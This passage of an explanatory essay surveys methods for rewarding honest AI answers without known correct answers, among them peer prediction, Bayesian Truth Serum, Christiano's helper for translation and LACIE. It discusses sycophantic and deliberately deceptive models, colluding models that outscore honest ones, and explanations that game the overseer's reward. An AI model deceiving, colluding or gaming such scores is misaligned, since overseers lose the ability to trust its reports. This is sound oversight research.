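So a buyer scores better by being honest, as long as the next buyer is honest too. This makes honesty by everyone a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. But the game has other equilibria. If every buyer always reports a good experience, each scores ln 0.71 ≈ −0.34, compared with an average of about −0.63 when everyone is honest. A single buyer who instead reported a bad experience would score only −0.62. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this as a weakness of peer prediction in general, because truth-telling is one equilibrium among many and uninformative ones can give scores at least as high.

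The website also has to know all of these percentages in advance. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, also from 2004, removes this requirement by asking each respondent for an answer and a prediction of how the whole group will answer. The answer earns

ln (actual share of the group that gave it / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score rewards respondents for predicting the group accurately. An answer does well if it is "surprisingly common", or more frequent than the group expected. In a large group, honest answers and predictions are an equilibrium, and the scorer never needs to know the correct answer.

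Suppose ten people explain *poser un lapin*. Four know that it means to stand someone up, and six think it refers to a conjuror's trick. The four expect others to make this mistake and correctly predict that 40% will give the right answer and 60% the wrong one. The six expect most people to agree with them and predict 10% and 90%. The geometric mean of the predicted shares is 17.4% for the right answer and 76.5% for the wrong one, so the right answer scores ln (0.40 / 0.174) ≈ 0.83 and the wrong one ln (0.60 / 0.765) ≈ −0.24. A majority vote would have picked the wrong answer. With these invented numbers, the right answer wins because the four people who know the meaning also foresee the mistake.

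*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the method by asking people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items did not exist, and the score heavily penalised anyone who claimed to recognise them.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) used it as a reward to reduce a language model's sycophancy, the tendency to adopt whatever opinion the user expresses. The model answers a true/false question many times while the user pushes an opinion, and each response also predicts how the other responses will split between true and false. Training with this reward cut the share of answers that flipped under pressure from 23% to 4% and raised accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. Without the score for predictions, the improvement disappeared. The researchers also tried three related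 mechanisms. Of these, only the one that gives rarer answers a larger reward, as the Bayesian Truth Serum does, reduced sycophancy, and they conjecture that this larger reward causes the reduction.

Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that their reward reflects the beliefs of a single model, because all the respondents are samples from it. The reward could train a model to keep answering "to stand someone up" when a user insists on the conjuror answer, but if the model itself believed the conjuror answer, the reward would not correct that belief.

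### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to different models that answer in ordinary text. Their slides introduce the idea with a puzzle about how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, although 3 seems obvious. Someone who knows this can often predict that others will say 3, but someone who says 3 has no reason to expect a 4. An observer who can't do the mathematics could therefore look for the person who predicts the others' answers better than they predict that person's.

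A dishonest participant could exploit this test by predicting the others carefully and answering the puzzle itself at random, which makes that participant hard to predict. To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues have a third party make the predictions, using only the answers. Each round has three roles:

- The source is the model whose answer receives the score.
- The target is another model that has answered the same question independently.
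- The expert is a model that predicts the target's answer, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. It can be much weaker than the other two.

The source earns

score = ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer)

The procedure repeats this with the models in different roles and adds up each model's scores as a source. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose a target answered "to stand someone up", and the expert gave that answer a probability of 0.2 before seeing the source's answer.

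| Source's answer | Probability after seeing it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "It means to miss an appointment without warning the other person." | 0.5 | ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 |
| "This is an idiom." | 0.22 | ln 1.1 ≈ 0.10 |
| "It means to play a trick, as a conjuror does." | 0.1 | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 |

An overseer who knows only English could run this procedure without knowing which answer is right. Unlike a majority vote, it works on long explanations that never match word for word, and it gives little credit to vague answers.

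In practice, the expert's prompt contains three earlier questions with both models' answers, followed by the new question and the source's answer. The earlier examples show the expert how the target usually answers, including its style. A program then reads off the probability that the expert assigns to the exact text of the target's answer, without the expert writing a prediction.

### What the theorem guarantees

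Qiu and colleagues prove a version of a known result. They assume that each participant has a "personal answer" to the question, and that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree on how likely every combination of personal answers is. Under these assumptions, honest answers and predictions form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant or expert a higher average reward.

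The proof rests on the fact that, with an ideal expert and honest answers, the average score equals the mutual information between the source's answer S and the target's answer T:

I(S; T) = average of ln [Pr(S, T) / (Pr(S) Pr(T))]

This measures how much knowing one answer tells you about the other. By the data-processing inequality, nobody can increase it by altering an answer without new information. A participant who replaces a specific explanation with "this is an idiom" can only keep or lose information. If a participant gives the same reply to every question, its answers reveal nothing about anyone else's, and the average score is zero. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) lists this as a basic requirement for measures of this kind. The zero score also removes the problem with the product reviews. If everyone always reported a good experience, the expert would know this in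 advance, and the reports would earn nothing.

But the theorem concerns honesty, and an honest answer can be wrong. A model whose personal answer is "to put down a rabbit" is honest when it gives that answer. The honest equilibrium can also tie with dishonest ones. If every model whose personal answer was "to stand someone up" said "to play a trick" instead, and vice versa, and the expert accounted for the swap, the answers would carry the same information and earn the same scores as honest ones.

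Mutual information is also symmetric in S and T, which weakens the intuition from the circle puzzle. With an ideal expert, two models would earn the same score from each other on every question, whichever of them knew more. A better-informed model can score higher only if its answers share more information with those of the rest of the pool. In Qiu and colleagues' tests with just two participants, the honest one often scored higher. The theorem does not explain this difference, which must come from flaws in the expert's predictions or from the rounds in the published procedure that pair a model with itself.

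Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, because models learn from different data, and they prove a second theorem without it. Here the participants and experts may disagree, but their priors must be independent draws from one population. If the pool is large enough, honesty is an approximate equilibrium: with probability 1 − δ, nobody can expect to gain more than ε by deviating. The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

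(16B / ε) × ln(B / ε + K / δ)

where K is the number of possible answers. B combines a limit on how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's with a limit on how far the priors can differ.

This number can be very large. With B = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a multiple-choice question with four options, the formula gives 720 participants and 720 experts. If an answer can be any English text of up to 1,023 characters, it gives about 800,000 of each. B = 1 is also optimistic, since the clear explanation in the table above already has a score of 0.92. These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary, so a much smaller pool may work, though the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

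### What happened in the experiments

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions from 85 fields, rewrote the multiple-choice ones to require written answers, and used the correct answers only to check the results. The participants were four copies of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one of which was instructed to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM, a model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the participants' size.

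The researchers first lowered a Llama model's accuracy by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the answer in each pair with the higher peer prediction score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of a model that judged the answers directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters.

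The same training had little effect on ordinary Llama models. Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores may be reliable for evaluating such models as they are, but it is disappointing for an overseer who wants better answers from an ordinary model. The damaged model presumably still had most of its knowledge, and three of the four participants were honest, so the training could steer it towards good answers. The experiment shows that peer prediction can undo deception, but not that it can bring out knowledge that an ordinary model fails to express.

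In evaluation, peer prediction gave larger models higher scores. The 405-billion-parameter Llama generally scored above the 70-billion one, and the 8-billion one scored lowest. Peer prediction was best at telling honest from deceptive answers when the expert was much weaker than the participants. Direct judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size, but peer prediction still worked with a hundredfold size difference.

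Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the expert to a juror who hears an informant. A lie does more damage to the predictions of a weak juror, who has to rely on the informant, than to those of a capable juror, who can work out most of the case alone. The informant therefore loses more reward by lying to a weak juror.

This advantage has a drawback. The table shows how well each method's scores correlated with whether answers were right, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

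| Size of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low even for a good score, but that can't explain why the peer prediction correlations turn negative. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, right answers tended to score lower than wrong ones. The choice of expert therefore matters a lot, and the researchers recommend trying several on a small set of tasks with known answers. This means the method may need some reference answers for setup, even though it doesn't use them during training.

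The results also varied by subject. The correlation between average scores and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction worked better on questions that require reasoning than on those that require knowledge. The researchers suspect that models agree more about what to expect in scientific subjects, which brings them closer to a shared prior. Understanding an idiom mostly requires knowledge, so the mathematics results are probably a poor guide to how well the method would work on *poser un lapin*.

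### When the other models make the same mistake

The theorems cover the case where one participant deviates while the others stay honest, so they don't rule out collusion. Qiu and colleagues made two or three of four participants deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive answers earned more than the honest ones. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers generally earned more, although the results were mixed when three of the four participants were deceptive.

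Models can produce the same effect without coordinating if they have learned the same misreading. Suppose three models in a pool of four translate *poser un lapin* as "to put down a rabbit" and one gives the correct meaning. The expert, which knows no French, makes these predictions (again with invented numbers):

| Source's answer | Target's answer | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
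|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Literal | Correct | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Correct | Literal | 0.30 | 0.15 | −0.69 |

Each literal answer helps to predict two of the other three answers and scores 0.42 on average. The correct answer scores −0.69. If trained on these scores, the model that understood the idiom would learn to translate it word for word.

This doesn't contradict the first theorem, because the shared prior no longer holds. When one model has the correct meaning, the expert assigns only a 15% probability to a literal answer from another model. But if the well-informed model can predict that the others will nearly always translate literally, it can score higher by doing the same. Miller and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with human reviewers. An economist on a mixed panel may have an opinion of a proposal and also some idea of what the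 computer scientists will think of it. If the scorer asks only for the opinion, the economist may shade it towards what the others will say. They compare this to a "yes man" who tells the boss what the boss already thinks.

Their remedy is to ask for both pieces of information separately. A model could answer, "It means to stand someone up, but a reader who knows only the individual words would say 'to put down a rabbit'." This would help the expert predict both kinds of target. The Bayesian Truth Serum does something similar by collecting predictions alongside answers. Both approaches require the well-informed model to predict the other models' mistakes, and an overseer would still have to make sure that the model labels the two meanings honestly.

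How often models share mistakes is therefore crucial. To test whether their method merely rewards similarity, Qiu and colleagues used honest and deceptive versions of models from three families, as well as a model that had learned to mislead people through training on human feedback. The method still worked best with weak experts in both cases. But a model told to deceive can choose among many false answers, whereas models that read a phrase literally all produce much the same words. The translation systems that Lee and colleagues tested on ambiguous English idioms shared this habit of reading literally. Mytsyk and colleagues cite Denisov-Blanch and colleagues (2026), who warn that polling models does not consistently improve accuracy and can amplify shared misconceptions.

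The problem also has a precise mathematical form. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (2026) notes that the information two answers share is at most the information that either has about the task:

I(first answer; second answer) ≤ I(task; first answer)

The inequality requires that the two answers have nothing in common except the task. When it holds, a high peer prediction score guarantees that the answers reflect something about the idiom. But models trained on similar web text also share habits from that text. If two models learned the same random misreading of each idiom, their answers would share a lot of information with each other but contain none about the true meanings.

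The method also fails to reward knowledge that only one model has, even if no model is wrong. If a single model has learned that *lapin* once meant a client who left without paying, mentioning this won't help the expert predict the other models' answers. In their slides, Qiu and colleagues propose a large and diverse pool, so that a model can never be sure that it alone knows something. They suggest the same remedy for collusion, but describe both fixes as "more like heuristics than robust solutions". They also propose adding people to the pool. With a few French speakers among the targets, the method would again reward the correct meaning of *poser un lapin*, but it would then rely on the human knowledge it was meant to do without.

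### Removing the reward for the obvious

*Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024), by Yuxuan Lu and colleagues, applies peer prediction to written reviews, scoring them by using a language model to predict one person's review from another's. They tested it on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp and on reviews of machine-learning papers, where the scores could separate human reviews from those written by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GEM, a related metric for generated text, estimates how much information a text shares with another text, which need not be a perfect reference.

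A simple score of this kind can reward a reviewer for repeating what anyone could learn from the paper's abstract. One of the two mechanisms in Lu and colleagues' paper therefore gives the predictor a synopsis from the start, so that a review earns credit only for information beyond it. The same change might help with idioms. The overseer could show the expert a word-for-word translation of the phrase and then calculate

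ln Pr(target | source, literal translation) − ln Pr(target | literal translation)

Suppose the expert now gives a literal answer from the target a probability of 0.75 before it sees the source, and 0.80 afterwards. The literal source then earns only 0.06, down from 0.98. This would remove most of the reward for a mistake the overseer can anticipate. It would not reduce the reward for the conjuror explanation if several models had learned it. The correct answer would still earn little in a pool where no other model gives it.

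### Does the score reward stated uncertainty?

A hedge can raise a peer prediction score if it helps the expert. Suppose a model answers that *poser un lapin* means "to stand someone up", with 90% confidence, or "to play a trick", with 10%. Suppose also that the expert uses these numbers directly as its forecast of the target's answer. Because the score is logarithmic, the model does best by stating the true chance that the target will give each answer. If only half of the other models know the idiom and the rest choose the conjuror, stating 90% gives an average log probability of

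0.5 ln 0.9 + 0.5 ln 0.1 ≈ −1.20

while stating 50% gives −0.69. The model would learn to say 50%, even if it had excellent evidence for the first meaning. Its stated confidence would describe the opinions of other models, and would match the chance of being right only if those models were right equally often.

The first theorem offers some protection for honest hedges. If a model's personal answer includes its doubts, leaving them out cannot increase its expected score as long as everyone else is honest and the expert is ideal. But an ideal expert learns what each phrase means when a particular model uses it. A model that always swapped "60% sure" and "90% sure" would give such an expert the same information, and earn the same score, as if it had used them correctly. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that stated confidence will be calibrated.

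The experiments measured accuracy and honesty rather than calibration, so they don't settle the matter either. When Qiu and colleagues prepared the deceptive answers, they used a filter to stop models from admitting they were lying. They instructed it to remove everything that could be seen as a caveat, which would include a sincere "I am not sure".

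## Rewarding an explanation for what it lets a reader predict

Peer prediction scores an explanation by how well it predicts other models' answers, so a mistake the models share can earn a high score. A foreign text is a more independent test, because its author chose the words without regard to how any model would interpret them. An overseer who reads only English can use an explanation of the French idiom *poser un lapin* to guess how a passage containing it continues, then compare the guess with the actual continuation.

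Christiano's proposal for the Klingon problem works this way. It trains a second model, the helper, at the same time as the language model:

1. The developer takes a passage of Klingon text and cuts it off partway through.
2. The helper explains the passage's phrases in English. It can also supply background facts.
3. A human who knows no Klingon uses this help to predict the next word.
4. Training adjusts the helper so that the human's predictions get better.
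5. The human then uses the same helper to grade English translations of Klingon sentences, and these grades become the reward for a translation model.

Step 5 would make reinforcement learning from human feedback usable again, because the human could ask the helper what each phrase means and check the translations against the replies.

### What explanations of the rabbit idiom would earn

Suppose a French passage says that a man *a posé un lapin* to Claire, and the next clause is *elle a dîné seule*, "she ate dinner alone". The overseer sees 20 possible next clauses, along with the helper's explanations of the words in them, and gives each clause a probability. Without an explanation of the idiom, all 20 look equally likely, so the real one gets 0.05. With the explanation "to stand someone up", it gets 0.20. If the developer uses the log score, the helper gains

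ln 0.20 − ln 0.05 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The table compares this with two wrong explanations. All the probabilities are invented.

| Explanation | Probability of the real clause | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| "To stand someone up" | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| "To play a trick on someone, as a conjuror does" | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| "To put down a rabbit" | 0.02 | −0.92 |

The correct explanation would earn the most even if every other model translated the phrase word for word, and nobody needs to know French to calculate the scores.

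This reward can also favor honest doubt. Suppose that passages with the idiom continue in one of two ways: someone waits, or someone laughs. A reader who believes the phrase is about standing someone up expects waiting with probability 0.8, and one who believes it is about a trick expects it with probability 0.2. If the helper's evidence gives the first meaning a 70% chance and the helper reports that chance, a careful reader expects waiting with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. This forecast is right given the helper's evidence, and its average log score is −0.66. If the helper instead claims to be certain of the first meaning, the reader's forecast rises to 0.8 and the average score falls to −0.75.

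The 70% here reflects evidence about the phrase, whereas a peer prediction score can teach a model to report how many other models share its view. But the reward only depends on doubts that affect the reader's predictions. If Klingon texts continue the same way whether a small animal is more like a frog or a toad, the helper gets the same reward for claiming 50% or 99% confidence that it is more like a frog.

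### Learning the prior

The helper is one case of a broader idea that Christiano calls learning the prior. A developer has data with known outcomes and wants predictions for new cases that may look different. Ordinary training fits a neural network to the data and relies on it to carry over. Christiano's alternative searches for a text Z, made up of background claims that a person can read, that maximises

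log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

Prior(Z) is how plausible a person finds the claims before looking at the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability the person gives to outcome y in case x, assuming Z is true. The sum runs over all the data. For idioms, Z is a set of explanations, x is a passage up to the cut, and y is what comes next.

Barnes, in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, explains a simplified version with photos of dogs. In the labelled photos, every husky stands on snow, but some of the huskies in the new photos stand on grass. Two rules fit the labelled photos equally well: a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or any photo with a lot of white in its lower half shows a husky. A neural network may learn the rule about white pixels and fail on grass. A person finds the rule about the dog more plausible, so that rule has a higher prior and is chosen.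 People then use the chosen rules to label some of the new photos, and a model learns to imitate those labels.

Asking people at every step of the search would take too long, so the method also trains two models to imitate their judgments of Prior(Z) and P(y | x, Z). To make judging easier, the developer can ask people which of two texts is more plausible instead of asking for a number. Neither model learns to predict the data directly, so a fact about huskies or French can improve the score only by appearing in Z, where a person can read it.

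Z can also express uncertainty. One of Christiano's examples is a claim that a disease's reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects, is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 3. Similarly, a set of explanations could list two meanings of *poser un lapin* with a probability for each.

### When an explanation gives away the answer

A commenter on the helper proposal asked what would stop the helper from giving false explanations that work just as well. Suppose the text is a list of fruit and the next word is the Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could say what the next word is, or claim that the text is about a spiky fruit that people put on pizza. Either way, the human would predict the right word but learn nothing true about the text so far.

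Two explanations of this kind would beat the correct one in the rabbit example:

| Explanation | Probability of the real clause | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| "To stand someone up" | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| "To make someone eat dinner alone" | 0.60 | 2.48 |
| "The next clause is the seventh on the list" | 0.99 | 2.99 |

The explanation about eating alone is more dangerous because it looks like a definition. An overseer who believed it would later mark down a correct translation of a sentence about missing a dentist's appointment.

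Hiding the next clause from the helper would not prevent this. A helper that is fluent in French can often predict the clause from the passage and put its prediction in the explanation. At the extreme, as Christiano points out, the helper could be another copy of the language model. The human would then make excellent predictions by repeating what the helper said.

### Reusing explanations, and its limits

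One remedy is to make the helper use the same explanation in every passage where the phrase occurs. Suppose the idiom appears in ten passages, and only one continues with a lonely dinner. The explanation "to stand someone up" gains 1.39 in each passage, or 13.9 in total. "To make someone eat dinner alone" gains 2.48 in one passage but might lower the reader's probability to 0.02 in the other nine, totaling about −5.8. Reuse also exposes wrong explanations that support each other. If the helper explained *dîner seul* as "to laugh at a joke", the conjuror explanation would predict the clause about Claire well, but the helper would then have to explain other passages in which people *dînent* without laughing.

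This remedy works best for a fixed dictionary. Christiano preferred a helper that answers questions about meaning, but a helper that can adapt its answer to the passage can also hide a prediction about the passage in that answer.

Reuse also can't rule out statistical rules that hold across many passages, such as "after *posé un lapin*, expect the word *seul*". Such a rule would still help predict new text without explaining what the phrase means, and a long enough list of them would amount to the language model written out in English.

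Some evidence suggests that models struggle to write explanations that apply beyond a single case. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested whether models' explanations help people predict how the models will behave on other inputs, and found that the explanations were not precise. The models were explaining their own behavior, though, so the result may not carry over to explanations of phrases.

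A developer could also test directly for explanations that give away the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a measure of explanations that corrects for this. To adapt this to idioms, a developer could show a second reader the explanation without the French passage. If this reader could already pick out the right clause, the explanation would be suspect. However, a correct explanation such as "to stand someone up" would also make a lonely dinner seem more likely, so a strict version of the test would penalize it too.

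### How much a prior can do

The other remedy is the prior. A person who reads "to make someone eat dinner alone" might find it too specific for a common idiom and give it a low prior. In the husky example, a low prior is enough to choose between the two rules, because they predict the labelled photos equally well. But an explanation that reveals the answer predicts better than one that doesn't, so the prior has to outweigh that advantage.

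Suppose a person gives a plain definition a prior of 1 in 100 and a contrived one a prior of 1 in a million. The contrived definition's log prior is lower by ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2. If it adds 0.1 more log-probability per passage than the plain one, its total score is higher after 93 passages, and a common idiom occurs far more often than that. The prior can prevent this only if the penalty grows with the amount of extra information in the explanation. The penalty would grow with a long list of special cases, since each one makes the whole explanation less plausible, but it would apply only once to a short rule that improves predictions everywhere.

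People may also misjudge plausibility. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* that a model given a problem and a wrong answer can write an explanation that makes the answer look correct. A search for explanations with a high prior could select for this skill.

Christiano was more hopeful about translation than about other uses of the idea. In reply to comments, he suggested that a crude prior might be enough. It would favor help that explains what terms mean, without strongly favoring particular meanings. Such a prior would reject "the next clause is the seventh on the list", because that explains no term. It would be less effective against false definitions, so the developer would still depend on reuse to reject those.

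Writing down everything a model knows is also difficult. Christiano at first imagined a text, Z, that could run to trillions of words, too long for anyone to read, with other models helping people find and weigh the relevant parts. He later said he expected Z to be about as large as the neural network, and was less optimistic about compressing it into a model. Nobody has a good method for judging how plausible so many claims are together. Searching for a better text is also hard, because a developer can't improve a long text by the small numerical steps that work for a neural network. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the form of these background claims as the central issue.

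Barnes discusses replacing the text with a neural network whose parts carry written labels, such as "this part detects dog ears". People could then use skills that are hard to put into words, but the labels might be false. A part that detects snow could be labelled "husky" without doing any worse on the labelled photos, so a person would have to notice that it responds without any sign of ears, a tail or fur. An equivalent mistake in a network that understands French would be to label a part "missed appointments" when it responds to the word *seul*. Barnes describes the scheme as a research proposal, with too many open questions to count as an algorithm.

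### Rewarding long answers through readers' forecasts

Researchers have trained models on what readers do with their answers, but in settings where the right outcome is known. The closest to the helper is the method of Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a model linguistically calibrated if people who read its text can make calibrated forecasts about related questions. A model writes a paragraph on a topic, a reader uses it to give probabilities for the possible answers to a question, and the model earns

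reward = ln (reader's probability for the correct answer)

Although this is a log score, a model doesn't score well by giving deliberately wrong answers with zero confidence. If it writes that *poser un lapin* has a 0% chance of being a kind of cheese, the reader still doesn't know what the phrase means and gives the correct answer a low probability.

Band and colleagues started with Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had it write many paragraphs on each topic. Another language model combined each topic's paragraphs into a one-paragraph summary, basing the confidence expressed in each claim on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs made the same claim, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. The researchers then trained Llama 2 to imitate the summaries, and trained it further with the reward above.

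In this second stage, two models replaced the human reader. One extracted the possible answers from the paragraph, and the other gave each answer a probability. Because the second model scored the answers separately, it could give 0.9 to two conflicting answers. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty whenever the probabilities did not add up to 1.

The resulting model had a much lower calibration error than versions of Llama 2 trained only to be factual, and was at least about as accurate. These results held for both human and simulated readers, and for science and biomedical questions that the model had not trained on. Its calibration was comparable to that of methods based on GPT-4, even though it got far more facts wrong. In a biography of the racing car designer Rory Byrne, it assigned 75% confidence to the claim that he had been a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren,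 and expressed uncertainty about where he was born. The version trained for factuality expressed no uncertainty about him.

On biographies, even the model that had only learned to imitate summaries was more accurate than the one trained for factuality. Band and colleagues attribute this to the imitating model's less precise claims.

The training used questions and correct answers from TriviaQA, so the method as it stands can't teach a model about Klingon. If the developer replaced the trivia question with "What comes next in this passage?", the correct answers would come from the text itself, and the result would be close to Christiano's helper. But giveaways would then be a problem. A paragraph that states the answer outright is ideal for someone who asks a trivia question. The overseer, however, uses the next French clause only to test whether the explanation is right, and a paragraph that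 states the clause would defeat that test.

### Rewarding answers that listeners rightly accept

LACIE simplifies the reader's task to accepting or rejecting an answer. To build its training data, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. A second model acted as the listener and judged each response by how confident it sounded. The researchers then compared the listener's decision with the correct answer and ranked the outcomes:

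- The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one (best).
- The listener rejects a right answer.
- The listener accepts a wrong answer (worst).

They used this ranking to make about 14,000 pairs of better and worse responses and trained models to prefer the better ones. The table shows results for Mistral-7B on new TriviaQA questions, with confidence measured by the listener's probability of accepting.

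| Training | AUROC | Calibration error | Accepted answers that were right | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0.15 | 56% | 1% |
| Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 63% | 9% |
| LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 69% | 25% |

The trained model also refused to answer much more often, although no training example contained a refusal. Five people then judged answers to just under 80 questions that they couldn't answer themselves. LACIE cut the number of wrong answers they accepted from 32 to 17, while the number of right answers they accepted barely changed, from 31 to 30. The test was small, but it suggests that the training helps human listeners as well as the simulated one.

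The ranking gives a model little reason to express fine degrees of confidence. Suppose the three levels were worth 1, 0.5 and 0. An answer with a chance p of being right would earn an average of p if it sounded convincing and 1 − 0.5p if it did not. The model would therefore score best by sounding sure when p is above two-thirds and unsure when p is below it. It would learn to sound as sure about *poser un lapin* with a 70% chance of being right as with a 99% chance.

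LACIE also counts tone and detail as signs of confidence, even when the details are invented. Before training, Mistral-7B wrote that it was sure about the date of Pearl Harbor because it remembered reading about the attack in school. The ranking scores a right answer backed by a false memory the same as one backed by a good reason, as long as the listener accepts both. As with the helper's false definitions, the reader reaches the right decision for a made-up reason. Like Band and colleagues' method, LACIE needs a known correct answer for every training question.

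### Training against a simulator of human decisions

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the imagined reader with one based on real decisions. Volunteers read short social media posts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. Each post came with a list of features to look for, written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3.1. Over four months, 2,452 people made 21,263 decisions, and only 51.3% of them were right.

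The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts how people will judge a post after reading a given explanation. On new posts it predicted 71.0% of individual decisions, close to the estimated limit of 72.9% for a simulator that doesn't know who is deciding. Without the explanations, a similar simulator managed only 60.8%, so the explanations did affect what people decided. The researchers then trained Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, to write explanations with the reward

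reward = 1 + ln (simulated probability that the reader decides correctly)

with a lower limit of −5. They tested the result on 693 new participants, each of whom saw explanations from one of four models. The accuracies below are estimates that adjust for differences between participants and between posts.

| What the reward was based on | Readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulator trained on human decisions | 63.7% |
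| Simulator trained on a language model's decisions | 55.1% |
| Whether the model's own verdict was right | 54.6% |
| Which explanation a language model preferred | 51.0% |

The model trained on its own verdicts could identify AI-written posts with 85.7% accuracy, but its explanations barely helped readers. So a model that can answer correctly won't necessarily explain the answer usefully. The model that judged explanations made things worse because, for 84% of the AI-written posts, it favored explanations that pointed to signs of human writing.

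The wording of these explanations can also give away the answer, even though Shu and colleagues did not allow them to state a verdict. They wanted readers to examine the posts themselves. For the same AI-written post, "neatly balanced emotional contrasts" suggests a machine, and "informal emotive language" suggests a person. In the original data, readers of AI-written posts were right 65.3% of the time when the explanation emphasised typical signs of AI writing, and 37.3% when it emphasised signs of human writing. The rise to 63.7% might mean that readers learned to notice better evidence, or that they picked up the model's verdict from its choice of words, and the reward is the same in either case.

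The method depends on known outcomes as well as recorded decisions. The researchers knew which posts were AI-written because they had generated them.

### Finding a reader who doesn't already know the answer

For the helper, the developer would need recorded predictions from people who can't read the language. These are easier to get than reference translations, since any English speaker could predict French clauses from the helper's explanations, and the developer could check the predictions against the text.

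Replacing human readers with a language model is risky. When Shu and colleagues did this, the model judged 76.4% of cases correctly, far more than people did, and training on its decisions helped readers much less. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their listener tended to rely on its prior knowledge, so they removed the answer from each response before showing it to the listener. A model trained on French would have the same problem with *poser un lapin*. It might predict the lonely dinner equally well after a correct explanation, a wrong one or none, and the helper would then learn nothing from the reward.

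A simulator trained on real readers avoids this at first but may become unreliable as the helper's explanations become less like the ones those readers saw. Shu and colleagues kept their simulator fixed during training and limited how far the model could move from its starting point. Barnes's scheme instead keeps collecting human judgments and retrains the imitators as the explanations change, so people would have to keep making predictions throughout the helper's training.

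## Rewards from automatic judges and translation quality models

People can't keep grading explanations throughout a long training run, so developers often collect human judgments once and train a model to imitate them, or use a general-purpose language model as the judge. Either kind of model can grade an explanation of *poser un lapin* for an overseer who reads only English, and researchers have used both to train models to translate idioms better. But these rewards are usually based on one finished translation, so a model gets no reward for admitting that it is unsure.

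### How a quality estimation model scores a translation

A quality estimation model takes a source sentence and a translation, without a reference translation, and outputs one number, usually between 0 and 1, for how well the translation conveys the source. CometKiwi, a widely used example, starts from a network already trained on text in many languages. The network turns the two sentences into a list of numbers, which a final layer converts into a score. Training then adjusts the network and the final layer until the scores come close to the ratings that people gave the same translations.

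Many of these ratings come from direct assessment, in which a person rates a translation from 0 to 100. The rater either reads the source language or compares the translation with one by someone who does. A developer can score a new translation without a reference answer only because people who know both languages supplied their judgment earlier. A French speaker who sees "to put down a rabbit" in a sentence about a missed dinner will give the translation a low rating, and the model can learn from enough such cases to mark down word-for-word translations of idioms.

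Nobody can supply such ratings for Klingon or whale calls. A developer could still run a quality estimation model on an unrated language and hope that what it learned from other languages carries over, but would have no ratings to check the result against.

### Training idiom translation on quality scores

Agarwal, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Rising Tide Lifts All Boats*, used these scores to train two small open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, to translate Chinese and Hindi idioms into English. The Chinese idioms came from an existing collection, with 1,000 for training and 623 for testing. The Hindi idioms came from film subtitles and from examples written by GPT-5, with 800 for training and 200 for testing. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, comparing four translations of each idiom at a time.

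The researchers compared four rewards. The gains below are averages over both models and both languages, in points on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

| Reward | What the developer must supply | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the source idiom | The idiom | 13.2 |
| Penalty for matching the literal meaning | A literal translation | 13.2 |
| Match with the idiom, minus match with the literal meaning | The idiom and a literal translation | 13.6 |
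| Match with the idiom and a reference translation | The idiom and a reference | 14.6 |

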